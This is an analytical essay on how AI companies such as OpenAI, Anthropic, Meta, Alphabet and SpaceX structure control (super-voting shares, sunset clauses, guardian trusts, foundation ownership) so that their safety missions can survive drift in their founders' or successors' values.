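# Designing AI institutions that stay safe if their founders' values drift

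## What it means for a founder's values to drift, and who can stop a company's leaders

The founders of some leading AI companies promised to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, wrote a public purpose into its charter. But a company can easily outlast the intentions of the people who set it up. Value drift is a change in what the people who control an organisation are trying to achieve, either because their own aims change or because their successors have different ones. The design problem is to use the period when people still trust the founders to build a structure that will work if those founders later want something else.

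At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked whether the world should trust him. He said it shouldn't. He pointed out that he held no super-voting shares (shares that carry extra votes) and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important" (Fast Company Middle East, *Sam Altman*). The board used that power in November, but he was back in four days. When an interviewer at Davos reminded him of the remark two months later, Altman replied, "The board did that," Fortune (2024) reported.

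### Four routes to drift

A small model by two economists, Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, helps to keep the causes of drift apart. A founder chooses between a clean way of doing business and a dirty one that earns more but harms outsiders. Write π for profit, d for the damage the dirty option does, and λ for the weight, between 0 and 1, that the founder gives to that damage. The founder chooses clean only if

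λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / d

In Hart and Zingales's example, the clean option earns $100 and harms nobody, while the dirty one earns $150 and does $60 of damage. The founder chooses the clean option only if λ, the weight she puts on harm to others, is above five sixths (50/60). Hart and Zingales treat λ as fixed. Value drift happens when λ changes, the profits change, or the choice passes to someone else.

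**The person changes.** Here λ itself falls, or was never as high as colleagues believed. OpenAI's founders worried about this in one another. In 2017 Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, was negotiating over a for-profit version of the organisation. Two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, warned him by email that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). They wrote that Musk had said he did not want such control but had shown them otherwise during the negotiation. In the same email, which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes, they also raised doubts about Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive. OpenAI released the correspondence while Musk was suing it, so the selection suits OpenAI,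 but the email was written long before the lawsuit.

**Money and rivalry change the person's incentives.** Suppose the dirty option's earnings rise from $150 to $155. The threshold then rises from 0.83 to about 0.92, and a founder whose λ is 0.9 switches to the dirty option even though their conscience hasn't changed. OpenAI's early history fits this pattern fairly well, at least by the account in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). The founders chose a nonprofit in 2015. In early 2017 they realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, by that summer they had agreed with Musk that a for-profit was the next step, and in March 2019 they announced one.

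Hart and Zingales show that rivalry can also make good behaviour cheaper. Under perfect competition, dirty rivals push prices down, so a firm gives up less profit by staying clean. With only two firms the result can reverse, because a clean firm loses the market to a cheaper, dirty rival and the damage happens anyway. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is then acceptable for the clean firm to do the harm itself. Frontier AI, with its handful of firms, looks much more like the two-firm case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators in, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

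**Successors differ from founders.** Founders retire, die, sell the company or lose a boardroom fight. Hart and Zingales remark in a footnote that a founder's loss of control is "bound to happen eventually". The successor may never have made the founder's promise, even if they are no worse than the founder.

**Guardians' values can change too.** A guardian is a person or body, such as a trustee, a foundation board or a safety committee, with the power to hold leaders (the founders and executives who run the company day to day) to a stated mission. A guardian's values can move away from the founder's or, if both belong to the same circle, shift along with them. Hart and Zingales say that later trustees of the Ford Foundation betrayed the founder's wishes, though they regard such cases as exceptions among charitable foundations.

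A more disputed example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker it accepted a board under independent directors who chose their own successors and guarded the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe two decades in which the two sides settled their conflicts in private, and then a public rupture in 2021, when the directors moved to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. In Unilever's telling, the board's chair had become "recklessly focus[ed]" on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It is at least as plausible that the directors were applying an old activist mission to a new subject. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.)

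### Amoral drift

A company can come to put profit ahead of ethics even when most of its shareholders care about ethics. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift" and explained it through hostile takeovers. In their example, a company is worth $100 if it stays clean and $150 if it pollutes. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it and announces that once he has a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110. A small shareholder who hates pollution knows that her own decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. If she sells and the bid fails, she has sold at the $120 price and can buy back at $100. If the bid succeeds, she has sold at $120 instead of $110. So she sells, and so does everybody else, including people who would have voted against the bidder's plans. He then makes the company pollute and keeps the difference between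 $150 and what he paid.

Hart and Zingales doubted that much of this still applies in the United States. Court decisions in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have made such two-price offers very difficult. Poison pills, a common takeover defence, in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. They thought the remaining pressure comes from directors' mistaken belief that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

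*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic but traced the pressure for profit to different groups. Both companies were private, with no scattered public shareholders. Both had employees whom they paid partly in shares, and technology giants that supplied their computing power and held a stake in their profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's employees had a lot at stake, since a share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter suggests that the two companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" when they weakened shareholders.

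This argument is persuasive about leverage but less so about motive. The chapter concedes that it can only speculate about what moved OpenAI's staff in 2023. Employees who threaten to resign over a chief executive's dismissal may do so because they like him or distrust the board, regardless of what their shares are worth. One of the chapter's premises is also out of date. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the company now has public shareholders as well as its superstakeholders.

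### How control of a company is divided

A company's charter, its founding legal document, states what the company is for, what kinds of share exist and which votes each kind carries. A share usually combines a claim on profits with a vote, but a charter can separate the two. In a typical American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and chooses the chief executive to run it. Founders who serve as executives and keep most of the votes therefore answer to a board they choose themselves.

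Four powers decide who can stop whom:

- **To appoint:** choosing the directors, or choosing the guardians.
- **To remove:** dismissing directors or the chief executive before their time is up.
- **To veto:** blocking a particular decision while leaving everyone in post.
- **To amend:** changing the rules, including the rules that grant the other three powers.

At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and a committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether to release a model, Stokel-Walker notes, so the committee has to overrule a decision that management has already made. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman had already proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

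The powers differ in how easily a guardian can use them. Appointment is slow, because a guardian may wait years for a vacancy and then has to hope that the new director behaves as expected. Removal is quick, but it turns a disagreement about one product into a fight over who runs the company. A veto blocks a single decision, so guardians can use it without starting that fight, but only if they learn of the decision in time. Amendment outranks all of these because it can take the other powers away. Anthropic has a provision, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch," that lets a large enough majority of stockholders get rid of the company's guardians and their powers.

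Besides their powers, directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone else. Directors of an ordinary corporation owe this duty to the shareholders, while directors of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, owe it to the charity's purposes. Courts apply the duty loosely. Under the American business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

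A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written in the charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since October 2025. PBC status gives directors legal protection if they put safety first, but it does much less to compel them to do so, partly because few people can sue.

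### Protecting founders is different from protecting the mission

In the same month that Altman praised the board's power to fire him, he said OpenAI would not go public soon because he expected to make decisions about superintelligence that stock-market investors "would view very strangely" (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). Both remarks sound like commitments to safety, but the board's power to dismiss the leader constrains him, while staying private frees him from those investors.

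Hart and Zingales list what a well-meaning founder can do to keep a company clean after selling it: stagger the directors' terms so that no bidder can replace them all at once, keep special voting shares, write the mission into the charter, install like-minded directors who choose their own successors, or give a large block of shares to a foundation. They also suggest letting shareholders vote on policy questions, which works only if enough shareholders share the founder's views. They assume the founder's preferences never change, so they don't need to ask what each device preserves. Special voting shares keep a person in control, so if that person's aims change, the company's aims change too. Writing the mission into the charter preserves its wording. A board that chooses its own successors keeps a like-minded group in place for as long as its members choose people like themselves.

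The two kinds of protection can coexist in one company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed before going public, describes a trust whose special shares elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also describes a single share, held by a company that the founders own, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the founders' share carries any claim on profits. As long as the founders believe in the mission, their share protects it from the hostile takeover in Hart and Zingales's model, because a bidder who bought every other voting share would still lack a majority.

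It also puts the founders in a strong position against the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic through that share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Before the prospectus appeared, Fried and Reiter had treated the power to dismiss the guardians as a safeguard for investors. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders, whom the guardians are there to watch, can use that power too. Founder protection can then defeat mission protection, because the votes that the founders gathered to keep investors out also count in deciding whether to keep the guardians.

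### When the lock is the problem

Making a company's founding purpose impossible to change would also be risky, because founding purposes can be wrong. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation said that the company would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". Without those two words, and with no means of amendment, the clause would have bound the company to publish its systems whatever it later learned about their dangers. Hart and Zingales doubt that a founder can describe the right decision in advance, since it depends on circumstances nobody can foresee, and they think courts might refuse to uphold a charter "set in stone". In a business, entrenchment (making the people in control hard to remove) also protects incompetent managers as well as principled ones. They argue that this is less of a problem for a charitable foundation, because giving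 money away is more a matter of taste than of competence.

Guardians are usually criticized for doing too little and giving way to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, because they are "agents without principals": nobody can replace them, and no pay scheme can reward them for serving a purpose as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Ben & Jerry's directors hurt Unilever's investors and got the opposite of what they wanted, because Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee what it needed to go on selling indefinitely. Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI's board as a similar case. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly acknowledge. In both, the guardians' plan failed because somebody else was able to undo it, which could equally be an argument for giving guardians more power.

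Outsiders can't always tell whether a company is drifting or correcting a mistake. For example, OpenAI and Musk describe the same change in the company's structure differently. OpenAI says that its nonprofit structure had to evolve to attract the capital the mission required, while Musk says in his lawsuit that the company betrayed the mission.

### Three questions

Whether a constraint was wise is therefore hard to settle. Whether it worked as a constraint is easier, and three questions go most of the way:

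1. Did guardians hold a power that the leaders could not remove alone?
2. Did they use it against the leaders' wishes?
3. Did the result stand a year later?

A mechanism *held* if guardians used it against the wishes of those in control and the result was still in force a year later. It was *overridden* if someone reversed, waived, bypassed or abolished it when it stood in the way. It is *untested* if nobody is publicly known to have used it against the wishes of those in control. Where a parent company is in charge, as Unilever was, the questions apply to the parent instead of the founder.

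A power that leaders can cancel by themselves fails the first question, even if it is written into the charter. The second question is there because, as Stokel-Walker observes, having a legal right to intervene is different from intervening. But it misses influence that outsiders can't see. A guardian whom leaders respect may get its way in private for years, as the Ben & Jerry's directors may sometimes have done before 2021. "Untested" therefore covers some mechanisms that work out of public view and others that would fail on first use.

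A year is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. It gives staff, investors and courts time to push back, which took four days at OpenAI and ran into the following year at Ben & Jerry's. It also means that, as of December 2026, no intervention from the past twelve months can count as having held.

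## Super-voting shares

Founders who want to sell most of a company and still run it usually keep shares with extra votes. In this dual-class structure, the public typically buys shares with one vote each and the founders keep shares with ten, while both kinds have the same claim on profits. The New York Stock Exchange refused to list such companies for about sixty years, until the mid-1980s, and many technology companies adopted the structure after Google used it for its 2004 listing, as Bebchuk and Kastiel recount in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). American exchanges still forbid a listed company to cut the votes of its existing shareholders, so founders generally set up the structure before going public.

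### The arithmetic of control

Suppose the founders own a fraction x of the equity, all of it in shares with k votes each, and everybody else has one vote per share. Then

founders' share of the votes = kx / (kx + 1 − x)

If founders own a fraction x of the company in shares with k votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founders hold a majority of the votes whenever kx is greater than 1 − x, or x is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, they keep a majority as long as they own more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes a share, 4.8% is enough.

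Meta, for example, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. According to a company filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces, about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were present or represented at its annual meeting in May 2026. The Class B shares were 16.3% of that total but had 66% of the votes.

The formula assumes that nobody except the founders owns high-vote shares, which is often untrue. Elon Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX, which would give him 88% of the votes if he held all the ten-vote shares and nothing else. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put his actual share at a little over 80%, because a small group of other insiders have ten-vote shares too. Non-voting shares push the other way. If a company hands every shareholder two non-voting shares for each share they already own, a founder can sell all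 the non-voting ones first without losing a single vote. The minimum stake for control then falls from 9.1% of the equity to about 3%. (Anthropic's founders need no minimum of this kind, since the majority attached to their single Class F share is fixed.)

### How common the structure is, and how investors have done

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard count of American initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first list their shares. According to his *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), 37 of the 90 IPOs in 2025 (41%) were by companies with dual-class shares, compared with 10.3% of all IPOs since 1980. Among technology companies, the 2025 figure was 15 of 31.

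Ritter also calculated three-year returns on 9,253 IPOs from 1980 to 2024 for an investor who bought at the first day's closing price. Dual-class companies trailed the market by 6.7 percentage points on average and single-class companies by 22. The gap was wider in technology, where dual-class companies beat established companies of similar size and valuation by 18.6 points, while single-class companies fell 2.4 points short.

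MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* measured returns from each company's IPO to the end of 2025 and found that the median company with several share classes trailed its benchmark by roughly 22 points a year, compared with 16 for the median single-class company. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier result, because the samples and periods differ and a few enormous successes can lift an average without moving the median. Neither result shows whether a company kept its founding promise, since a company could produce excellent returns for investors by abandoning it.

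On average, the extra votes do not seem to keep founders in their jobs longer. Adams and Ferreira followed 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. Over the ten years after listing, the chief executive at the time of the IPO could expect to spend 6.5 years in post at a single-class company and 6.2 at a dual-class one. For founders, the difference between the two kinds of company was seven weeks, well within the margin of error. Founders outlasted other chief executives by about a year at both kinds of company.

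I would be a mistake to conclude from this that super-voting shares are harmless.

  

Many dual-class companies have no dominant founder. In an older sample that Adams and Ferreira review, the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of these companies. A founder can also step down as chief executive but keep the votes, and a study of job tenure would count that as a departure.

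### Why the case for founder control weakens with age

Bebchuk and Kastiel, two legal scholars, object to making dual-class shares permanent, whether or not they make sense when a company lists. A founder who is the best person to lead a company at 27 may be a poor choice at 57, because she has aged or the industry has changed. Founders also tend to sell shares over time without giving up control, so they bear less and less of the cost of their own bad decisions. When they die, control may go to heirs whom no investor chose.

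Nor will founders usually fix the problem themselves. Suppose that switching to one vote per share would raise a company's value by G, and that control is worth B to a founder who owns a fraction x of the equity. She gains from the switch only if

xG > B

If giving up control would raise her company's value by $1 billion, a founder with a 10% stake would do so only if control were worth less than $100 million to her. Bebchuk and Kastiel focus on the private benefits of control, such as perks and prestige. For a founder with a mission, the value of control also includes the power to turn down profitable but harmful business. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives apart, since either one leads a founder to keep her votes.

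In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) tested the prediction about age. They paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and profitability and had gone public within two years of them. They compared the two groups on Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and their matches 2.81, a premium of about 14%. The premium was largest where a relatively young founder still had a top job. It shrank over the following years and became a discount seven to nine years after listing. Only about a fifth of the dual-class companies merged their share classes within a decade.

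The pattern fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's account, but it doesn't prove that the shares caused the decline. Cremers and colleagues point out that investors may pay a high price for a company in high demand and let it keep dual-class shares, and that their excitement may then wear off.

### The reply: founders need time

Stretch (2016), Facebook's general counsel, made the standard case for founder control in *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term*, arguing that the structure let the company pursue Mark Zuckerberg's long-term vision without distraction from short-term pressures. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cites Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders, who used similar power to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but concedes that such shares entrenched failure in many other cases.

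There is a serious argument for super-voting shares. Investors who can't see how a slow project is going may mistake it for a bad one and throw out the management, so a founder they can remove will choose projects that look good quickly. Safety work is even harder for investors to judge, because its best result is that nothing happens. But super-voting shares give the same protection to a founder who uses the time for something else. Musk has even presented his control as a precaution in itself, which is reassuring only to people who trust him. When he asked for more votes at Tesla, he said he wasn't comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the recommendation of firms that advise shareholders how to vote.

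### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends the extra votes when a specified event occurs, usually by converting the high-vote shares into ordinary ones. The event determines which kinds of drift the clause can guard against.

| Extra votes end when | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of years has passed | A founder whose aims or abilities have changed, and heirs | Anything that happens before the date |
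| The founder's stake falls below a set level | A founder who has sold most of her shares | A founder who changes her mind but keeps her shares |
| The founder dies or becomes incapacitated | Control by heirs, or by people acting in the founder's name | Any change in a healthy founder |
| The founder leaves a named job | A founder who moves on but keeps the votes | A founder who stays |

Bebchuk and Kastiel favour having super-voting shares expire ten or fifteen years after the IPO, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder approve an extension. Cremers and colleagues' results support a vote after seven years on whether to keep the shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, also recommends seven years, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

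Founders prefer clauses they can control. In a study reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, Kim and Michaely found that two thirds of 920 dual-class companies had some kind of sunset clause, but that most of these clauses depended on the founder selling or transferring shares. In its 2019 prospectus, the office-rental company WeWork proposed a more unusual clause that would have halved the votes on its high-vote shares if its founder, Adam Neumann, and his wife had not given $1 billion to charity within ten years. A clause like that at least tests whether a founder has kept a promise, although a promise to put safety first would be far harder to verify than a promise to give away $1 billion.

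All of these sunset clauses have a further problem for a company with a mission. When the extra votes disappear, control passes to the ordinary shareholders, who may care even less about the mission than a founder who has drifted. To replace the founder with a faithful guardian, a clause would have to transfer the votes to somebody with a duty to the mission, such as a foundation.

### Meta: a lawsuit stops a plan

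In 2015 Zuckerberg owned about 15% of Facebook and had 53% of the votes. He wanted to give away most of his fortune, but could part with only about $6 billion of stock before losing his majority. Facebook's lawyers suggested the non-voting dividend described above, which would add two new Class C shares for every existing share. According to KTMC, the law firm that later sued to stop the plan, he could then have given away about $35 billion and still controlled the company with 4% of its equity.

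A special committee of three outside directors negotiated with Zuckerberg on behalf of the other shareholders. One of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, passed Zuckerberg information about the committee's progress and concerns during the talks, according to court documents described in BloombergQuint's *Facebook Scraps New Share Class in Rare Win for Investors* (2017). The committee approved the plan unanimously. Shareholders approved it in June 2016, but only because Zuckerberg voted for it. KTMC says 80% of the votes cast by public shareholders were against it.

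A Swedish pension fund, AP7, led a class action in Delaware against Facebook's plan to issue Class C shares. Facebook dropped the plan on Friday, 22 September 2017, when Zuckerberg was due to testify at a trial starting the next Tuesday. The company has never revived it. The lawsuit worked as a check on him through the prospect of a trial, since no judge ever ruled on the plan.

The victory was narrow, though. Zuckerberg said Facebook's rising share price would let him keep control for at least twenty years anyway, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Facebook Abandons Plans to Change Share Structure, Avoiding Lawsuit* (2017). Reuters' *Facebook’s Board Wants to Keep Mark Zuckerberg From Strong-Arming His Successor* (2016) reported that under the existing rules he could leave the company, keep his majority and perhaps pass it to his descendants, whereas the abandoned plan included a sunset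 that would have converted his high-vote shares once he stopped leading the company. KTMC dismissed those terms as largely meaningless, partly because he could have taken unlimited leave to work in government, but they were the only departure clause on offer, and the lawsuit eliminated them along with the non-voting shares.

### Uber and WeWork: investors and the need for money

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five large investors demanded it. Uber was facing a series of scandals, including staff complaints of sexual harassment. Kalanick owned about 10% of the company but had only about 16% of the votes, while the five investors together had around 40%, because early investors also held high-vote shares. If he had been the only holder of ten-vote shares, his stake would have given him 53% of the votes.

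Kalanick still had the right, obtained a year earlier, to fill three board seats. Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued in August to cancel that right, and in September Kalanick used it to appoint two directors without warning the rest of the board. The board responded by approving a move to one vote per share, as part of an investment by the Japanese company SoftBank that closed in January 2018. Kalanick never returned as chief executive. The share structure had failed to protect him because investors who wanted him out held many of the super-voting shares.

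Neumann's position at WeWork looked much stronger, since he had a majority of the votes. When the company published its prospectus in August 2019, his shares carried twenty votes each. Investors balked at the losses, Neumann's dealings with the company and his control over it. WeWork cut his votes to ten a share in September, then postponed the IPO. The delay put the company in danger, because it was spending cash quickly and a $6 billion loan depended on the IPO. On 24 September Neumann stepped down as chief executive and accepted three votes a share. By the formula, the stake he needed for a majority had risen from 4.8% to 25% in six weeks.

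Nobody had the votes to make Neumann do this, but WeWork needed money, and investors wouldn't provide it while he was in charge. SoftBank took control in a rescue the following month, on terms that offered him a package worth up to about $1.7 billion. His departure also lasted, but investors at both companies were protecting their investment. There is no reason to expect them to put the same pressure on a founder whose drift in values makes them money.

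### CBS: directors try to dilute a controlling family

Sumner Redstone controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS through his family's holding company, National Amusements, which had about 80% of the votes and roughly a tenth of the equity at each. In 2016, when Redstone was 93, Viacom's former chief executive and a long-serving director went to court, alleging that he could no longer read, write or speak coherently. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that in a deposition he failed to respond when asked for his family's original name. The parties settled that August before any judge had decided whether he was competent, and he kept control. To invoke an incapacity clause, somebody would likewise have had to prove his incapacity against the wishes of the people around him.

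In practice his daughter, Shari Redstone, came to exercise the family's power. By May 2018 CBS's independent directors feared that she would force the company to merge with Viacom. They sued, and the board voted 11 to 3 to give all shareholders new voting shares, which would have cut the family's votes from about 80% to about 17%. The day before the vote, National Amusements had used its majority to rewrite CBS's bylaws so that such a step needed approval from 90% of the directors. A Delaware judge declined to restrain the family in advance.

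The directors' plan never took effect. CBS withdrew it in a settlement that September, as its chief executive, Leslie Moonves, left over allegations of sexual misconduct. The two companies merged in December 2019. The family had overridden the board by using its voting shares to change the rules during the dispute, and neither the court nor a shortage of capital stopped it.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

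Founders now control three of the largest AI developers. At Meta, Zuckerberg owns about 14% of the company but has nearly 60% of the votes, according to the Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic order that campaigns as a shareholder. This majority lets him defeat any proposal he opposes. A proposal to give every share one vote failed with 26.5% of the total vote. By the Sisters' calculation, it won 85.2% when his shares were excluded.

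Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, has no departure clause. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, but they still have about 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the equity, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. They can therefore replace the board that oversees Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They could be a useful check on him if they cared more about safety than he did, but nothing obliges them to act as one.

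SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, goes further than either. In most dual-class companies the board can still dismiss a founder, even if he can then replace the board. Wang and Binnie of Reuters reported that, under SpaceX's prospectus, only a vote of the Class B shareholders could remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that vote. Bebchuk called the provision "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

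At all three companies, the founders could take away any guardian's power, so founder control fails the first test of a constraint on leaders. The forces that stopped Neumann and Zuckerberg are also weaker here. Meta and Alphabet earn large profits, and even after Alphabet sold new stock in 2026, its high-vote shares still had about 59% of the votes. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, but public investors then gave it more than $85 billion on Musk's terms.

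Lawsuits may also be harder to bring. SpaceX's rules prohibit investor class actions and send shareholder disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers expect a challenge to those rules. If the rules are upheld, SpaceX's shareholders will not be able to bring the kind of case that AP7 brought against Facebook.

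## Companies owned by foundations

A founder can give her voting shares to a foundation so that they don't pass to heirs or the stock market after her death. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that has no owners and controls an ordinary company. Bosch, Bertelsmann and Ikea all have owners of this kind. The form is most common in Denmark, where foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations and 70% of stock market value, as Hansmann and Thomsen report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018). The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882. Few other mechanisms have been used long enough to show what happens after everyone who knew the founder has died.

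### How a founder hands over control

The founder gives the foundation a controlling block of shares. Danish law makes the gift irrevocable, so she can't take the shares back and her children can't sell them. Founders have usually done this late in life. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) suggests that a typical entrepreneur might make the transfer some thirty years after starting the company. Foundation ownership therefore deals mainly with successors who don't share the founder's aims. It does much less about a founder who changes her mind in mid-career, which is the more pressing worry at AI companies whose founders still run them. Even a founder who makes the gift early can sit on the foundation's board and keep directing its votes.

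The charter fixes the foundation's purpose. Hansmann and Thomsen quote as typical the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker. The foundation must first secure "the continuation and development of the companies" on a sound business basis, and then give its remaining profits to charity. Danish law does not require a charitable purpose. Many charters also require the foundation to keep a majority of the company.

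A charter like Hempel's protects the company, but it doesn't necessarily protect the public from the company. Directors bound by it might struggle to justify abandoning a profitable product that endangered outsiders. An AI founder who wanted directors to be able to do so would have to state plainly in the charter that safety comes first, even before the survival of the business.

The founder picks the foundation's first board. After that, the members generally choose their own successors, although some charters reserve seats for the founder's descendants or let an outside body appoint members. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Employees have a legal right to elect a third of a foundation's board, but Hansmann and Thomsen found that employees used this right at only 21% of the foundations in their study. The board votes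 the foundation's shares in the company and so chooses the company's directors, who appoint the chief executive.

Nobody can vote out the foundation's directors, and no bidder can buy the foundation's shares without their consent. The directors also have little money at stake. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, they earned an average of just over $13,000 a year, without bonuses or stock options, and a tenth were unpaid. Their average age was 64, so most were not looking for a better job.

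The Danish regulator supervises these foundations lightly. It checks that a foundation obeys its charter and the law, but it can't intervene in business decisions. It can replace board members only for gross violations, which do not include running a company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case, involving a foundation set up to evade creditors. Private parties generally have no standing to sue over mismanagement. If a foundation's directors drift slowly from the founder's purpose while staying within the wording of the charter, it is hard to see who would stop them.

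### Control without most of the capital

A foundation can control a company while outside investors supply most of the money. Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is publicly traded. Its parent, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025), reports holding more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes; BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) puts its share of the votes at 77%. If a quarter of a company's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, that quarter holds 2.5/3.25 of the votes, or 77%.

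Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* sets out what those votes can do under the company's rules. A simple majority generally passes a resolution, so the foundation can elect directors by itself. An amendment to the articles of association needs two thirds of the votes cast and two thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. The foundation can therefore block any amendment alone, but with about a quarter of the capital it can't pass one unless other investors agree or most of them aren't represented at the meeting. This is a sensible division of powers for a guardian, because the foundation can remove the people in charge, but neither it nor they can rewrite the rules without outside support.

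American founders can't easily copy the Danish model. A 1969 tax law prevents private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in a business. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey survived as an exception. The closest equivalent in AI is the OpenAI Foundation.

### Stability, debt and survival

Thomsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 with other limited companies, of which there were about 50,000 in any year. They excluded financial firms. Because the average foundation-owned company had 817 employees and the average company had 38, they also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with larger companies and with family firms. The table gives the difference that remained after they adjusted for size, profitability and industry.

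| Foundation-owned companies compared with | All others | Larger companies | Family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation in the largest owner's stake (percentage points) | −3.5 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Managers leaving per year, if the company had not just made a loss | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Equity as a share of assets (percentage points) | +11 | +8 | +6 |
| Index of long-term behaviour (scale of 0 to 1) | +0.012 | +0.007 | +0.010 |

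Foundations are clearly steady owners, and their companies borrow less. The evidence that these companies lose fewer managers is weaker. In the raw data, they lost more managers a year than other companies, 0.13 against 0.07, and the difference reversed only when Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for their having more managers to lose. Their advantage over family firms is also only marginally significant.

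Foundations' patience with managers also has limits. After a loss-making year, departures at foundation-owned companies rose to about the same rate as at companies in general, and were about 0.07 a year higher than at family firms. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that owner-managers find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives, whereas a foundation's board does not have this difficulty. The data don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, so this is an interpretation. If it is right, foundations leave managers alone while business is good and act when it isn't. This is useful in an owner, but it depends on problems showing up in profits.

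The index of long-term behaviour combines nine accounting measures, among them research spending, debt maturity and changes in staff numbers. Foundation-owned companies scored barely higher than the rest. They scored lower than other large companies on the part of the index that covers investment. That result might come from how research was measured, because the researchers could record only whether a company reported any research costs, and many unlisted companies don't report them. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a foundation owner makes a large company invest more for the future.

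Thomsen and colleagues estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting beyond forty years, compared with 10% for other companies. Much of that gap would appear even if foundation ownership had no effect on survival. A company that passes to a foundation at age thirty has already survived thirty years, while the comparison group includes start-ups that failed in their second year.

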